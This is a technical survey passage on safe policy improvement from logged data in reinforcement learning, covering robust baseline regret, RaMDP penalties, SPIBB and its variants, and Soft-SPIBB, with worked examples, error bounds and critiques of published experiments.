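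To make the result safe, the algorithm compares the new policy's lowest performance across the models in Ξ with the logging policy's highest. It returns the new policy only if the first is higher, and otherwise returns the logging policy. If the true model is in Ξ, which has probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is no worse than the logging policy.

But this comparison evaluates the two policies in two different models, at most one of which is true. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two decisions. The effects of the first decision are known exactly, and the logging policy's action there earns 1 less than the best one. At the second, both policies take the same action, which has an unknown and much larger effect.

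| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The robust method keeps the logging policy because the new policy's worst case, −9, is below the logging policy's best case, 10. Yet the new policy is better by 1 in both models. If the uncertainty is large enough, the logging policy fails this test even when compared with itself.

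Petrik and colleagues therefore maximise the worst-case difference:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. It needs no separate safety check, because the logging policy scores 0 and so the maximum is at least 0. The solution is therefore at least as good as the logging policy in every model in Ξ, which means the admissible loss is zero. In the example, the solution is the new policy.

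For problems with a single decision, the best rule keeps the baseline's decision wherever the range of possible treatment effects includes zero, according to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025). No such state-by-state rule is available in sequential problems, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the system reaches the others.

The best policy may also need to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose one action improves on the logging policy by 1 in the first of two possible models and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of ½.

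Later work on larger problems calls this objective, maximising the worst-case difference from the baseline, relative pessimism. *ARMOR* (2022) notes that the policy with the best worst-case performance may not beat the baseline when deployed. In the setting of *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one parameter balances pessimism against fitting the data. Maximising the worst-case difference gives an improvement guarantee for every value of that parameter, whereas maximising worst-case performance gives one only for some values.

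### Why the exact problem is hard

Petrik and colleagues prove that maximising the worst-case difference is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard.

When the objective is the new policy's performance alone, the worst model is easy to find because lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another. The algorithm can therefore treat each state-action pair separately. When the objective is the difference between the new policy's performance and the logging policy's, the same transition probabilities determine both. Making a state worse harms the new policy but may harm the logging policy more. Which harm is larger depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transition probabilities everywhere else.

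The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Petrik and colleagues translate any such formula into a pair of policies and an uncertainty set, where choosing the transition probabilities at certain states amounts to choosing truth values. The difference in return between the two policies reaches its lowest possible value exactly when those truth values satisfy the formula. An efficient way to find the worst model would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem efficiently.

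If the analyst knows exactly what happens under the logging policy's own actions, the logging policy performs the same in every model in Ξ. Maximising the difference is then the same as maximising worst-case performance, which takes polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this always holds. It sets e(s,a) to 0 for the actions that the logging policy takes and solves the resulting robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues argue that the logs usually cover those actions well, and that an error there tends to affect both policies alike, but they do not prove that the resulting policy is safe.

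### Penalising rarely logged actions

A simpler approximation, the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), keeps the estimated transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty from each reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − (γR_max/(1 − γ)) · e(s,a)

An error of e(s,a) in the transition probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by at most e(s,a) times the largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ). The penalty covers this error at every step, so if the true model is in Ξ, a policy never performs better in the adjusted model than in the true one. An ordinary MDP solver can find the best policy in the adjusted model. The algorithm then compares that policy's adjusted performance with the logging policy's highest performance in Ξ, as before.

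Since e(s,a) is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), an action with four times as many records has half the penalty. The penalties are large because they are set as if each possible error could send the system from the best state to the worst. In the running example, with V_max in place of R_max/(1 − γ), 1,000 records of every pair would give a penalty of 0.21 per move. The best policy makes 8.6 moves on average after discounting, so its total penalty is about 1.8. This lowers its performance from 0.6 to −1.2 in the adjusted model, although no policy in the grid can score below 0. Its adjusted performance would exceed 0.4, the logging policy's true performance, only with about 80,000 records of every pair.

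Laroche and colleagues made the size of the penalty adjustable. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) writes the penalty as κ/√N(s,a). The theory gives a κ of about 6.6 in the running example, but Laroche and colleagues got their best results with 0.003, about 2,200 times smaller. At that size the penalty discourages rare actions, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

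### Experiments and objections

Petrik and colleagues compared the methods on a small model of customers using a website, with 12 stages of a visit, 3 levels of customer satisfaction and 4 actions. Attempts to move a customer to the next stage failed 90%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the satisfaction level. The policy to be improved was the best one that ignored satisfaction. Over 40 runs with each amount of data, the approximate regret algorithm gave the largest average improvement when there were few samples. The naive method could do much worse than the old policy, and RaMDP was extremely conservative.

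They also tested the methods on trading electricity with a battery. The problem had about 1,000 state-action pairs, but the physics of the battery was known, so the only uncertainty was how the price moved between 10 levels. The old policy came from a simplified model with 3 price levels. The approximate regret algorithm did best in most cases, but the results are averages over only five runs.

Both experiments report only average improvement, which is weak evidence of safety. In the website experiment, the data came from a uniformly random policy rather than the policy being improved. The data therefore included every action, which data from a deterministic logging policy would not have. But the random data covered the old policy's actions no better than any others, which removes one of the researchers' reasons for ignoring model errors for those actions.

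Laroche and colleagues left the approximate regret algorithm out of their comparison for three reasons. First, their logging policies gave every action some probability, so setting the error to 0 for the logging policy's actions would set it to 0 everywhere and turn the algorithm into the naive method. Second, except on simple problems, the algorithm is too slow to run the many times needed to measure safety. Third, keeping a guarantee would require a conservative safety check, which failed every time in their experiments. The first reason is the most serious, because with a deterministic logging policy the logs contain no data on the other actions.

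The researchers did include the robust MDP and RaMDP, which rely on the same kind of check. The check always failed, so both methods should have returned the logging policy, but the researchers reported the unchecked policies instead. In the five-by-five grid, the robust MDP produced policies that stayed near the centre, where the logs had the most data, and never headed for the goal. RaMDP behaved similarly when κ was 0.004 or more and like the naive method when it was 0.002 or less. At 0.003 its average was among the best, but its 1%-CVaR showed that some policies trained on small sets of logs were catastrophic. An analyst with one set of logs and no simulator would have no reliable way to find such a narrow range.

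### Enough data for every pair

With enough data on every state-action pair, this caution is unnecessary, and the analyst can deploy the best policy in the estimated model. Petrik and colleagues bound how far this policy can fall short of the optimal one, and Laroche and colleagues turn the bound into a condition on how often each state-action pair must appear in the data.

Suppose that the estimated transition probabilities are within ε of the true ones at every pair, and that the rewards are known. Each step then adds an error of at most εV_max to a policy's estimated value. Summed over a discounted run, the errors come to at most x = εV_max/(1 − γ). If π̂ is the best policy in the estimated model M̂, then

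ρ(π̂, M) ≥ ρ(π̂, M̂) − x ≥ ρ(π_b, M̂) − x ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − 2x

The middle step holds because no policy beats π̂ in M̂, and the other two apply the error limit to each policy in turn. The loss is within ζ if ε is at most ζ(1 − γ)/(2V_max). Putting this into the error function gives the condition for every pair:

N(s,a) ≥ 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

The extra 2 inside the logarithm allows for some error in the estimated rewards. In the running example, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is about 24.9, so each pair needs about 8 million records, and all 100 pairs need about 800 million. At eighteen moves per run, that is at least 44 million runs, and far more if the logging policy rarely takes some of the actions.

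Halving the allowed loss quadruples the number of records needed for each state-action pair. Reducing the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the requirement only to about 9.5 million. The number of states matters much more, because ln 2^|S| grows in proportion to |S|. With 1,000 states, each pair would need about 225 million records. More states also mean more pairs, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of states, as Petrik and Russell also note.

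The condition is this demanding partly because it guarantees more than safe improvement. The chain of inequalities still holds if the best possible policy replaces π_b, so data that meet the condition are enough to find a policy within ζ of the best. Petrik and colleagues prove a less demanding bound for the exact regret solution. It weights the error at each pair by how often the best policy and the logging policy visit it, so pairs that neither visits do not count.

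The naive method's bound depends on the largest error at any state-action pair, so a single rare action can make it uninformative. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the largest error was 2, the maximum. In the grid, this gives a bound of 80 on the loss, although no policy can lose more than 1. They responded by requiring enough data only at the pairs where the new policy may differ from the logging policy.

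## Keeping the logging policy where data are scarce (2017 to 2019)

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the logging policy only at state-action pairs that the logs cover well. At every other pair, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the logging policy. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the logging policy, not the statistical bootstrap used in held-out tests. Laroche and colleagues released a first version in 2017 and published the final one in 2019. The method needs no held-out test and takes about as much computation as finding the best policy in the estimated model.

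### The algorithm

The user supplies the logs, the logging policy's action probabilities and a threshold N∧. SPIBB then works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs. The pairs with fewer than N∧ records form the fallback set.
2. Build the estimated model M̂ from all the logs.
3. Starting with the logging policy, compute the value of each action in each state of M̂ under the current policy.
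4. In each state, give every fallback action the probability it has under the logging policy. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

This is ordinary policy iteration with a restriction in step 4. Laroche and colleagues write Π_b for the set of policies that match the logging policy on the fallback set, and call the algorithm Π_b-SPIBB. It returns the policy in Π_b that performs best in M̂. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) defines the fallback set slightly differently, also including pairs whose count equals the threshold.

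In the clinic example, with a threshold of 10, only treatment C is in the fallback set. Whatever happened to the two patients on C, the new policy gives C to 0.2% of patients, as the doctors did. The other 99.8% get treatment A, because its estimated recovery rate is higher than B's. The new policy's true performance is 0.998 × 0.6 + 0.002 × 0.3, or about 0.599. The naive method's would be 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the two patients on C.

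SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there reach the threshold. If only one does, its probability stays the same because the others keep theirs. SPIBB therefore cannot improve a deterministic logging policy, because the logs contain at most one action per state. Scholl and colleagues ran into this with a hand-written logging policy for a simulated boat. They had to make it choose at random 10% of the time to get records of other actions.

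### One update with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state with four actions, where actions 1 and 4 are in the fallback set and actions 2 and 3 have enough records. The table also includes two variants, Π_≤b and Π_0, which restrict the fallback actions differently.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Logging policy | Π_b | Π_≤b | Π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
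| 1 | 1 | too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Π_b-SPIBB leaves actions 1 and 4 at probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.7 to action 3 because its estimated value is higher than action 2's. The naive method would put all the probability on action 4, for an estimated value of 4, but that estimate rests on few records and may be as misleading as the two recoveries on treatment C.

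Π_b-SPIBB keeps taking action 1, although that action looks like the worst choice. Laroche and colleagues consider this a weakness when the logging policy is already good. If a good policy takes an action only rarely, either the action is bad or the policy is exploring, so copying its rare actions means copying its mistakes and experiments.

Π_≤b-SPIBB therefore uses the logging policy's probabilities as upper limits for the fallback actions. The update goes through the actions from the highest value to the lowest. Action 4 comes first and gets its limit of 0.2. Action 3 is next and has no limit because it has enough records, so it gets the remaining 0.8 and action 1 gets nothing. If no action in a state has enough records, the limits add up to 1, so the update keeps the logging policy there.

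The guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB does not extend to Π_≤b-SPIBB. A few unlucky records can make a good action look bad, and Π_≤b-SPIBB will then drop it, which also stops data collection on that action. Laroche and colleagues suggest that Π_b-SPIBB may be the better choice when an organisation plans to deploy the policy, log its behaviour and improve it again.

Π_0-SPIBB, which appeared in the 2017 version, gives every fallback action a probability of zero, and this proved unsafe. To test it, Laroche and colleagues built a logging policy that tended to walk along the walls of the grid, where a stray move could cause a heavily penalized collision. The better route through the middle was rarer in the logs. At some log sizes, only the route along the wall had enough records, so Π_0-SPIBB removed the better route and performance fell sharply, both on average and in the worst runs.

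### The guarantee

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues gives the admissible loss for a chosen threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy from Π_b-SPIBB performs at most ζ worse than the logging policy, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

The square root is the error function from the previous section, evaluated at the threshold, with an extra factor of 2 in the logarithm because the rewards are also estimated. It bounds the model error at every pair outside the fallback set. The factor V_max/(1 − γ) converts that bound into one on the error in performance, as in the naive method's bound.

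The bracket contains the estimated gain, which is how much the new policy beats the logging policy in M̂. It can't be negative, because the logging policy belongs to Π_b and the new policy is the best in that set. A large estimated gain offsets part of the error term. If it exceeds the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual improvement.

The analyst knows the gain only after computing the policy. A threshold set in advance therefore has to assume a gain of zero.

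### How the proof handles the fallback set

Write ε for the square root in the theorem. The proof needs a bound on how far the estimated performance of a policy can be from its true performance. For every policy π in Π_b, it claims that

|ρ(π, M) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ 2εV_max/(1 − γ)

The rest takes one line. Both the new policy and the logging policy are in Π_b, so the bound applies to each of them, and the two errors add up:

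ρ(π_new, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ≥ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) − 4εV_max/(1 − γ)

The first inequality is the difficult one because a policy in Π_b takes fallback actions whenever the logging policy would, and ε does not bound the model error at those state-action pairs. For a pair with a single record, the L1 distance between the true and estimated probabilities can be close to 2, its maximum.

The proof in the 2017 version does not deal with this. It bounds the error at the well-sampled pairs and then adds up the errors over a whole run, but a run can also pass through fallback pairs, whose errors enter the sum without a bound.

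The published proof avoids estimating the fallback pairs one by one. It rewrites the problem as a semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision can cover several steps. Each decision is an option, a small plan that starts at a well-sampled pair (s,a):

1. Take action a in state s.
2. In the next state, draw an action from the logging policy.
3. If the drawn action is in the fallback set, take it and go back to step 2.
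4. If the drawn action is well sampled, discard it and end the option. The policy now chooses freely among the well-sampled actions in that state.

All policies in Π_b copy the logging policy on the fallback set, so they behave identically while an option is running and differ only in which option they start next. Their performance therefore depends only on the reward each option collects and where and when it ends.

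The logs contain direct evidence about both. The logging policy produced the logs, so the steps after each record of (s,a) are the kind the option would take. Suppose the threshold is 100, the logs contain (s,a) 1,000 times, and the logging policy then takes some fallback action 2% of the time. About 20 of the 1,000 records continue through that action. Twenty is below the threshold and too few to estimate the action's effects accurately, but those records appear among the option's 1,000 outcomes in roughly the right proportion. The option has 1,000 samples, so the usual concentration inequalities apply to it.

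An option can last many steps, so the reward it collects can be as large as V_max. The error in that reward and the error in where the option ends can each contribute up to εV_max. The bound for each policy therefore contains a factor of 2, and the theorem has a factor of 4 where the condition for the naive method has 2.

The argument works only if the logs consist of runs under the logging policy itself. Logs from another policy would show what happens after (s,a) when that policy takes over, so they would give no direct evidence about the option. In the 2017 version, Laroche and colleagues listed Π_b-SPIBB as a method without this requirement.

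The concentration inequality applies to the average of an option's observed outcomes, whereas SPIBB plans in M̂, which estimates each step separately and combines the estimates. The two calculations agree with unlimited data but usually differ with finite logs, so the inequality alone does not cover M̂. The inequality also assumes that the options were fixed beforehand, but they depend on which pairs are in the fallback set, and so on the same logs that supply their outcomes.

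To see why copying helps, suppose a state has 100 actions, the logging policy takes each 1% of the time, and the logs contain five records of each. The estimate for each action is poor, so a method that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the luckiest. If the policy instead copies the logging policy, only the average over all the actions matters, and all 500 records contribute to estimating it. In the clinic, two lucky recoveries on C inflate the new policy's estimated performance by 0.002 × 0.7 = 0.0014, compared with 0.7 for the naive method.

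### The threshold in theory and in practice

Setting the estimated gain to zero and solving Theorem 2 for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

In the running example, the fraction is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is 24.9, so the threshold is about 32 million records for each pair. The naive method needs only a quarter as many, 8 million, but it needs them at all 100 pairs, while SPIBB needs 32 million only at the pairs it changes.

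Every run visits the initial state at least once. If the logging policy takes each of two actions there half the time, both would reach the threshold after at most about 64 million runs, and SPIBB could not choose between them until then. With fewer records, the method is still safe because it returns the logging policy.

The estimated gain reduces the number of records needed. The largest possible improvement in the grid is 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. If the new policy achieved all of it in M̂, the error term could be as large as 0.3 and ζ would still be 0.1. An error term of 0.3 requires about 3.5 million records per pair, a ninth of the number above.

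The thresholds that work in experiments are far smaller. With N∧ = 10, the error term in the running example is

(4/0.05) · √( (2/10) · 24.9 ) ≈ 179

in units of V_max. Since returns lie between −V_max and V_max, no policy can lose more than 2V_max. In the grid no return is below 0, so a policy can't lose more than the logging policy's 0.4. The estimated gain can't rescue the bound, because it is also at most 2V_max.

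| Threshold N∧ | Error term, in units of V_max |
|---|---|
| 5 | 253 |
| 10 | 179 |
| 100 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 80,000 | 2 |
| 2 million | 0.4 |
| 32 million | 0.1 |

Below about 80,000 records, the bound is weaker than the trivial limit that holds for any policy. Accepting a higher failure probability δ makes almost no difference. With δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time, the error term at a threshold of 10 is still 170.

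The real errors are much smaller than the bound. With ten records of a move in the grid, the L1 distance between the estimated and true probabilities is typically around 0.3, but the error function gives 2.2, which is more than the largest possible distance of 2. Like RaMDP's penalty, the bound also treats each error as if it led to the worst possible outcome, although a misjudged move in the grid ends in a neighbouring square of similar value.

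With a threshold of 10, the method is a heuristic. Theorem 2 still holds, but its bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful, so the evidence that the method is safe has to come from experiments. Laroche and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their best results came at a threshold of 5, which was lower than the theory required. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a search on randomly generated problems found that 10 worked best. Scholl and colleagues settled on 10 for their random problems and 7 for the boat. These searches relied on simulators where the true performance of every policy can be measured.

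Setting the threshold N∧ too high does limited harm, because raising it moves the new policy towards the logging policy, and at a high enough value the two are the same. Laroche and colleagues tried values from 5 to 1,000 in 2017 and found that safety depended little on the choice, although higher values gave smaller improvements. The threshold is a number of records, so unlike the penalty in RaMDP, it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. That scale is one reason why the best penalty in the experiments of Scholl and colleagues was 0.05 on random problems and 2 for the boat.

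Scholl and colleagues also tested what happens when the user requires a meaningful guarantee. In the boat problem, a person tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions. The logging policy scores 29.5, and the best policy scores 43.1. For an admissible loss of 8 and δ = 0.05, they put the threshold at about 1.8 million, although Theorem 2 gives about 2.1 million for the values they list. With either threshold, SPIBB would have returned the logging policy unless the logs contained far more than 10 million steps, so they left SPIBB out of the test. Methods from 2023 reach smaller thresholds with the same kind of argument.

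### Grid and random problems

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on the running example's grid with 100,000 sets of logs at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 runs. Both versions of SPIBB improved on the logging policy on average. Their 1%-CVaR did not collapse, whereas the naive method's did, as did RaMDP's on small logs.

The 2017 version describes the failures in more detail. It used the same grid with different rewards, 100 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting a wall, and 1,000 sets of logs per setting. In 12 million runs, some state-action pairs occurred in every run, others only once in several million, and a few never. Pairs that headed into a wall were most likely to have exactly one record when the logs contained about 1,000 runs. The naive method did worse on average with 1,000 runs than with 10.

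At a threshold of 100, the worst 10% of policies from Π_≤b-SPIBB had a higher average performance than all runs of the naive method, the robust MDP or RaMDP. At a threshold of 5, the worst 1% of policies from Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB came within about 10 points of the logging policy, on a scale where the goal is worth 100. Laroche and colleagues attribute part of that gap to noise in measuring performance. Π_b-SPIBB was safe but improved more slowly than Π_≤b-SPIBB.

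The same experiments included a value-based variant that averages logged returns to estimate what the logging policy would earn from each fallback pair. After taking a fallback action, the system follows the logging policy for the rest of the run. Estimating these averages takes far fewer records than estimating transition probabilities, because the bound on a single number does not contain 2^|S|. In the running example the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 7.6. But each fallback pair still needs some records, and the variant was unsafe on small logs, so it does not appear in the later experiments.

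To check that the results did not depend on one grid, Laroche and colleagues did another 100,000 runs, each on a newly generated problem. Each problem had 50 states according to the main text, but 25 according to the appendix. There were four actions, each leading to one of four possible next states. The goal was the state that took longest to reach under the best policy, and that policy's performance averaged about 0.6.

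The experiments used logging policies of nine qualities, with η from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0 is the performance of choosing uniformly at random and 1 is that of the best policy. Each logging policy started as a softened version of the best policy that usually took the best action but sometimes took others. The procedure then moved probability from the best action to random ones, one state at a time, until performance fell to the target.

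Good logging policies are the hardest to improve safely, and the normalised score reflects this. A uniformly random policy scores about −0.1 at η = 0.1, where it is hardly worse than the logging policy, but −9 at η = 0.9. An algorithm that departs too readily from a good logging policy therefore has a very low 1%-CVaR.

Laroche and colleagues found that SPIBB outperformed the existing methods on these problems in both mean performance and safety. RaMDP was much less safe here than in the grid, even at its best setting, and they suspect the grid happened to suit RaMDP.

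The design favours SPIBB to some extent. The logging policies came from the best policy's action values, so actions with few records are usually bad, and both versions of SPIBB avoid making them more likely. Scholl and colleagues reduced this advantage in their experiments by adding a second goal after constructing the logging policy, so that the policy no longer reflected full knowledge of the problem.

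The comparison used 10,000 trials with logging policies of quality 0.9 and another 10,000 on the boat problem. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, had the best mean performance, especially with plenty of data. SPIBB and its relatives, which limit how far the policy may move from the logging policy, had better 1%-CVaR when data were scarce. Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB were the weakest in this group, behind versions that allow graded departures from the logging policy. The naive method's 1%-CVaR on the boat problem was too low to appear on the plot.

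These trials confirm the safety advantage over the naive method but not the lead in mean performance that Laroche and colleagues reported. Scholl and colleagues tuned RaMDP's penalty separately for each problem, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tuning the competing methods

Laroche and colleagues searched over the main setting of each competing method and kept the value that worked best.

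| Method | Setting | Values tried | Value in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | failure probability | 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Robust MDP | failure probability | 0.05 to 1 | 0.1, without the safety check |
| RaMDP | penalty κ | 0.0001 to 100 | 0.003, without the safety check |

The held-out test used part of the logs to train a policy, then mixed that policy with the logging policy in proportions from 0 to 1 to form eleven candidates. It used the rest of the logs to compute a lower bound on each candidate's performance and returned the candidate with the highest bound. The bounds came from the t-test, because the exact concentration inequality was too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. Three ways of reweighting the logged returns gave similar results.

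A failure probability of 0.9 means that the "lower bound" should be below the true performance only 10% of the time. The t-test normally subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated performance, but at 0.9 the multiple is about −1.28, so the method adds 1.28 standard errors. It therefore favors candidates with noisy estimates, when a safety test should do the reverse. Laroche and colleagues chose 0.9 as the best compromise. A value of 1 gave a higher mean but was very unsafe on small logs.

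The setting gave the held-out test its best chance of producing improvements, but the test has no useful guarantee there. The comparison therefore can't show whether a user who wants 90% confidence should prefer SPIBB. At that level, the t-test would mostly keep the logging policy, and SPIBB with a threshold from Theorem 2 would always keep it at these log sizes.

Changing the failure probability had little effect on the robust MDP, which returned the logging policy whenever the log had fewer than 50,000 runs. Without the safety check, it performed worse than the naive method both on average and in the 1%-CVaR.

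SPIBB's threshold also came from trying several values on the same simulated problems. None of the methods had a meaningful guarantee at the values used, so the experiments compare four tuned heuristics. SPIBB's practical advantage in these experiments is that it worked with a wide range of thresholds, whereas RaMDP worked in the grid only with κ close to 0.003.

### A version with a neural network

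Counting state-action pairs only works if states recur. In a system with continuous measurements such as position and speed, almost every state in the logs is unique, so almost every pair would be in the fallback set. Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to this case by combining it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the value of each action in a state.

A DQN learns from one logged transition at a time. For a transition with reward r and next state s′, the usual training target is r plus γ times the highest predicted value among the actions in s′. This lets overestimates spread to earlier states, as they do in the estimated model. SPIBB-DQN replaces the target with

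y = r + γ · [ Σ π_b(a′|s′) · Q(s′,a′) over fallback actions + p · max Q(s′,a′) over well-sampled actions ]

where p is the probability that the logging policy takes some well-sampled action in s′. If the four actions in the earlier table were available in s′, a normal DQN would value the state at 4, the estimate for the rarely logged action. SPIBB-DQN would value it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 3, which is 3.

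For systems with finitely many states and ordinary counts, Laroche and colleagues prove that this rule has a unique solution, equal to the values that Π_b-SPIBB computes from the estimated model. The neural network therefore approximates the same policy without building a model.

SPIBB-DQN uses pseudo-counts instead of counts. The pseudo-count of a state-action pair is the sum of the similarities between its state and each logged state where the same action was taken. For example, three records with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a pseudo-count of 1.5. The threshold works as before, but the result depends on the choice of similarity measure, and Theorem 2 does not cover SPIBB-DQN.

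The test used a simulated helicopter that starts in the lower left of a square and must land near the upper right corner. The state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions. Each of the nine actions is a combination of thrusts, and the motion includes random noise. Landing very close to the target earns up to 10. Landing more than a quarter of the square's side from the target or exceeding the speed limit earns a negative reward, down to −1.

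Laroche and colleagues generated 20 sets of logs at each size, trained 15 networks on each set and repeated this for every threshold, giving 300 networks per setting. With 10,000 logged steps, ordinary DQN averaged −0.5, near the bottom of the scale. It was also erratic, and on one set of logs where it did well, averaging 1.7, networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of training produced very different policies.

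On the same set of logs, SPIBB-DQN gave stable results at thresholds of 4 or more, and in the main experiment it improved on the logging policy. RaMDP did only slightly better than the ordinary DQN and far worse than the logging policy. The researchers tried eight values of κ and, to save computing time, used 75 networks for each, fewer than in the main experiment.

Computing the pseudo-counts is slow because each logged state must be compared with all the others. For 10,000 steps this took about 20 minutes, nearly as long as training a network, and the time grows with the square of the number of logged steps. The deployed policy must also compare each new state with the logs before acting, to determine which actions are in the fallback set.

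## Graded limits on deviation and the error in their proof (2019 to 2022)

SPIBB lets the new policy differ from the logging policy only at state-action pairs with enough records. With a threshold of 10, the new policy must copy the logging policy at a pair with nine records but may change it completely at a pair with ten. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced this rule with a gradual one. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows changes at every pair, but the fewer records a pair has, the smaller the change can be. The paper also gives a proof that the method is safe, but the proof depends on an assumption that fails in very simple models.

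### A budget for each state

In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is an error function and ε is a budget that the user sets (not the model error that ε stood for in earlier formulas). Moving probability from one action to another changes both actions' probabilities, so it uses an amount of the budget equal to the probability moved times the sum of their errors. With a budget of 0, the new policy is the logging policy. With a very large budget, the constraint has no effect and the method becomes the naive one.

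Π_b-SPIBB is a special case in which the error is infinite on the fallback set and ε/2 elsewhere. No finite ε allows a change to the probability of a fallback action. The probabilities of the other actions can change by at most 2 in total, so their error-weighted change is at most ε and the limit doesn't restrict them.

Nadjahi and colleagues use two error functions. The first, e_P, is the familiar bound on the error in the transition probabilities. The other, e_Q, bounds the error in a single number, the value of taking action a in state s and following the logging policy afterwards:

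e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(2|S||A|/δ) )

The error in that value is meant to be at most e_Q(s,a) · V_max. This bound is tighter than one based on e_P because e_Q omits the factor 2^|S|. With 100 records in the running example, e_Q is 0.39 and e_P is 0.71.

### Spending the budget

Soft-SPIBB runs ordinary policy iteration in the estimated model, with the budget as a constraint on each improvement step. The exact version solves a linear program in every state, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The approximate version is a faster procedure that starts from the logging policy's probabilities:

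1. Take the action with the lowest estimated value.
2. Move its probability to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of its own error.
3. Subtract the cost from the budget. If the budget limits the transfer, try the next-best receiving action.
4. Repeat with the next-lowest action until the budget runs out or no better action is left.

No transfer may use more than half the remaining budget on either of the two actions, so the total never exceeds ε.

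For example, suppose the logs for the four-action state from the previous section contain 15, 61, 61 and 24 records of the four actions. In the running example, with δ = 0.1, the actions' values of e_Q are about 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The budget is 0.55.

Action 1 has the lowest value. Moving its probability to action 3 gains 2 in value, or 4 per unit of action 3's error. Moving it to action 4 would gain 3, but only 3.75 per unit of action 4's error, so action 3 gets the whole 0.1. This uses 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15 of the limit and leaves 0.40.

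Action 2 is the next to lose probability, and action 4 now offers a larger gain per unit of error than action 3 (2.5 against 2). The cap on action 4 is 0.40/(2 × 0.8) = 0.25, and moving that much from action 2 uses 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.325 of the error allowance. The remaining 0.075 is enough to move another 0.075 from action 2 to action 3.

| Action | Estimated value | Error | Logging policy | Approximate | Exact |
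|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.585 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.38 | 3.47 |

The exact solution moves action 1's probability to action 4 instead. The approximate rule does not find this transfer because it divides the gain by the receiving action's error alone, although the error of the action that loses probability also counts toward the limit. The approximate rule loses little here. Π_b-SPIBB, with a threshold between 24 and 61, would reach only 3.0 because it could not raise action 4's probability above 0.2.

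The approximate version can also cycle between policies, because each step starts again from the logging policy. Nadjahi and colleagues prevent this by accepting a new policy only if it improves on the current one.

### The guarantee for one improvement step

The simpler of their two theorems requires a policy to be "advantageous" in the estimated model as well as within the budget measured with e_Q. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, its average action value is at least as high as the logging policy's, where an action's value is the expected return from taking it and then following the logging policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets both conditions performs at most ζ = εV_max/(1 − γ) worse than the logging policy.

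The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in performance:

ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a Q_b(s,a) · [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)]

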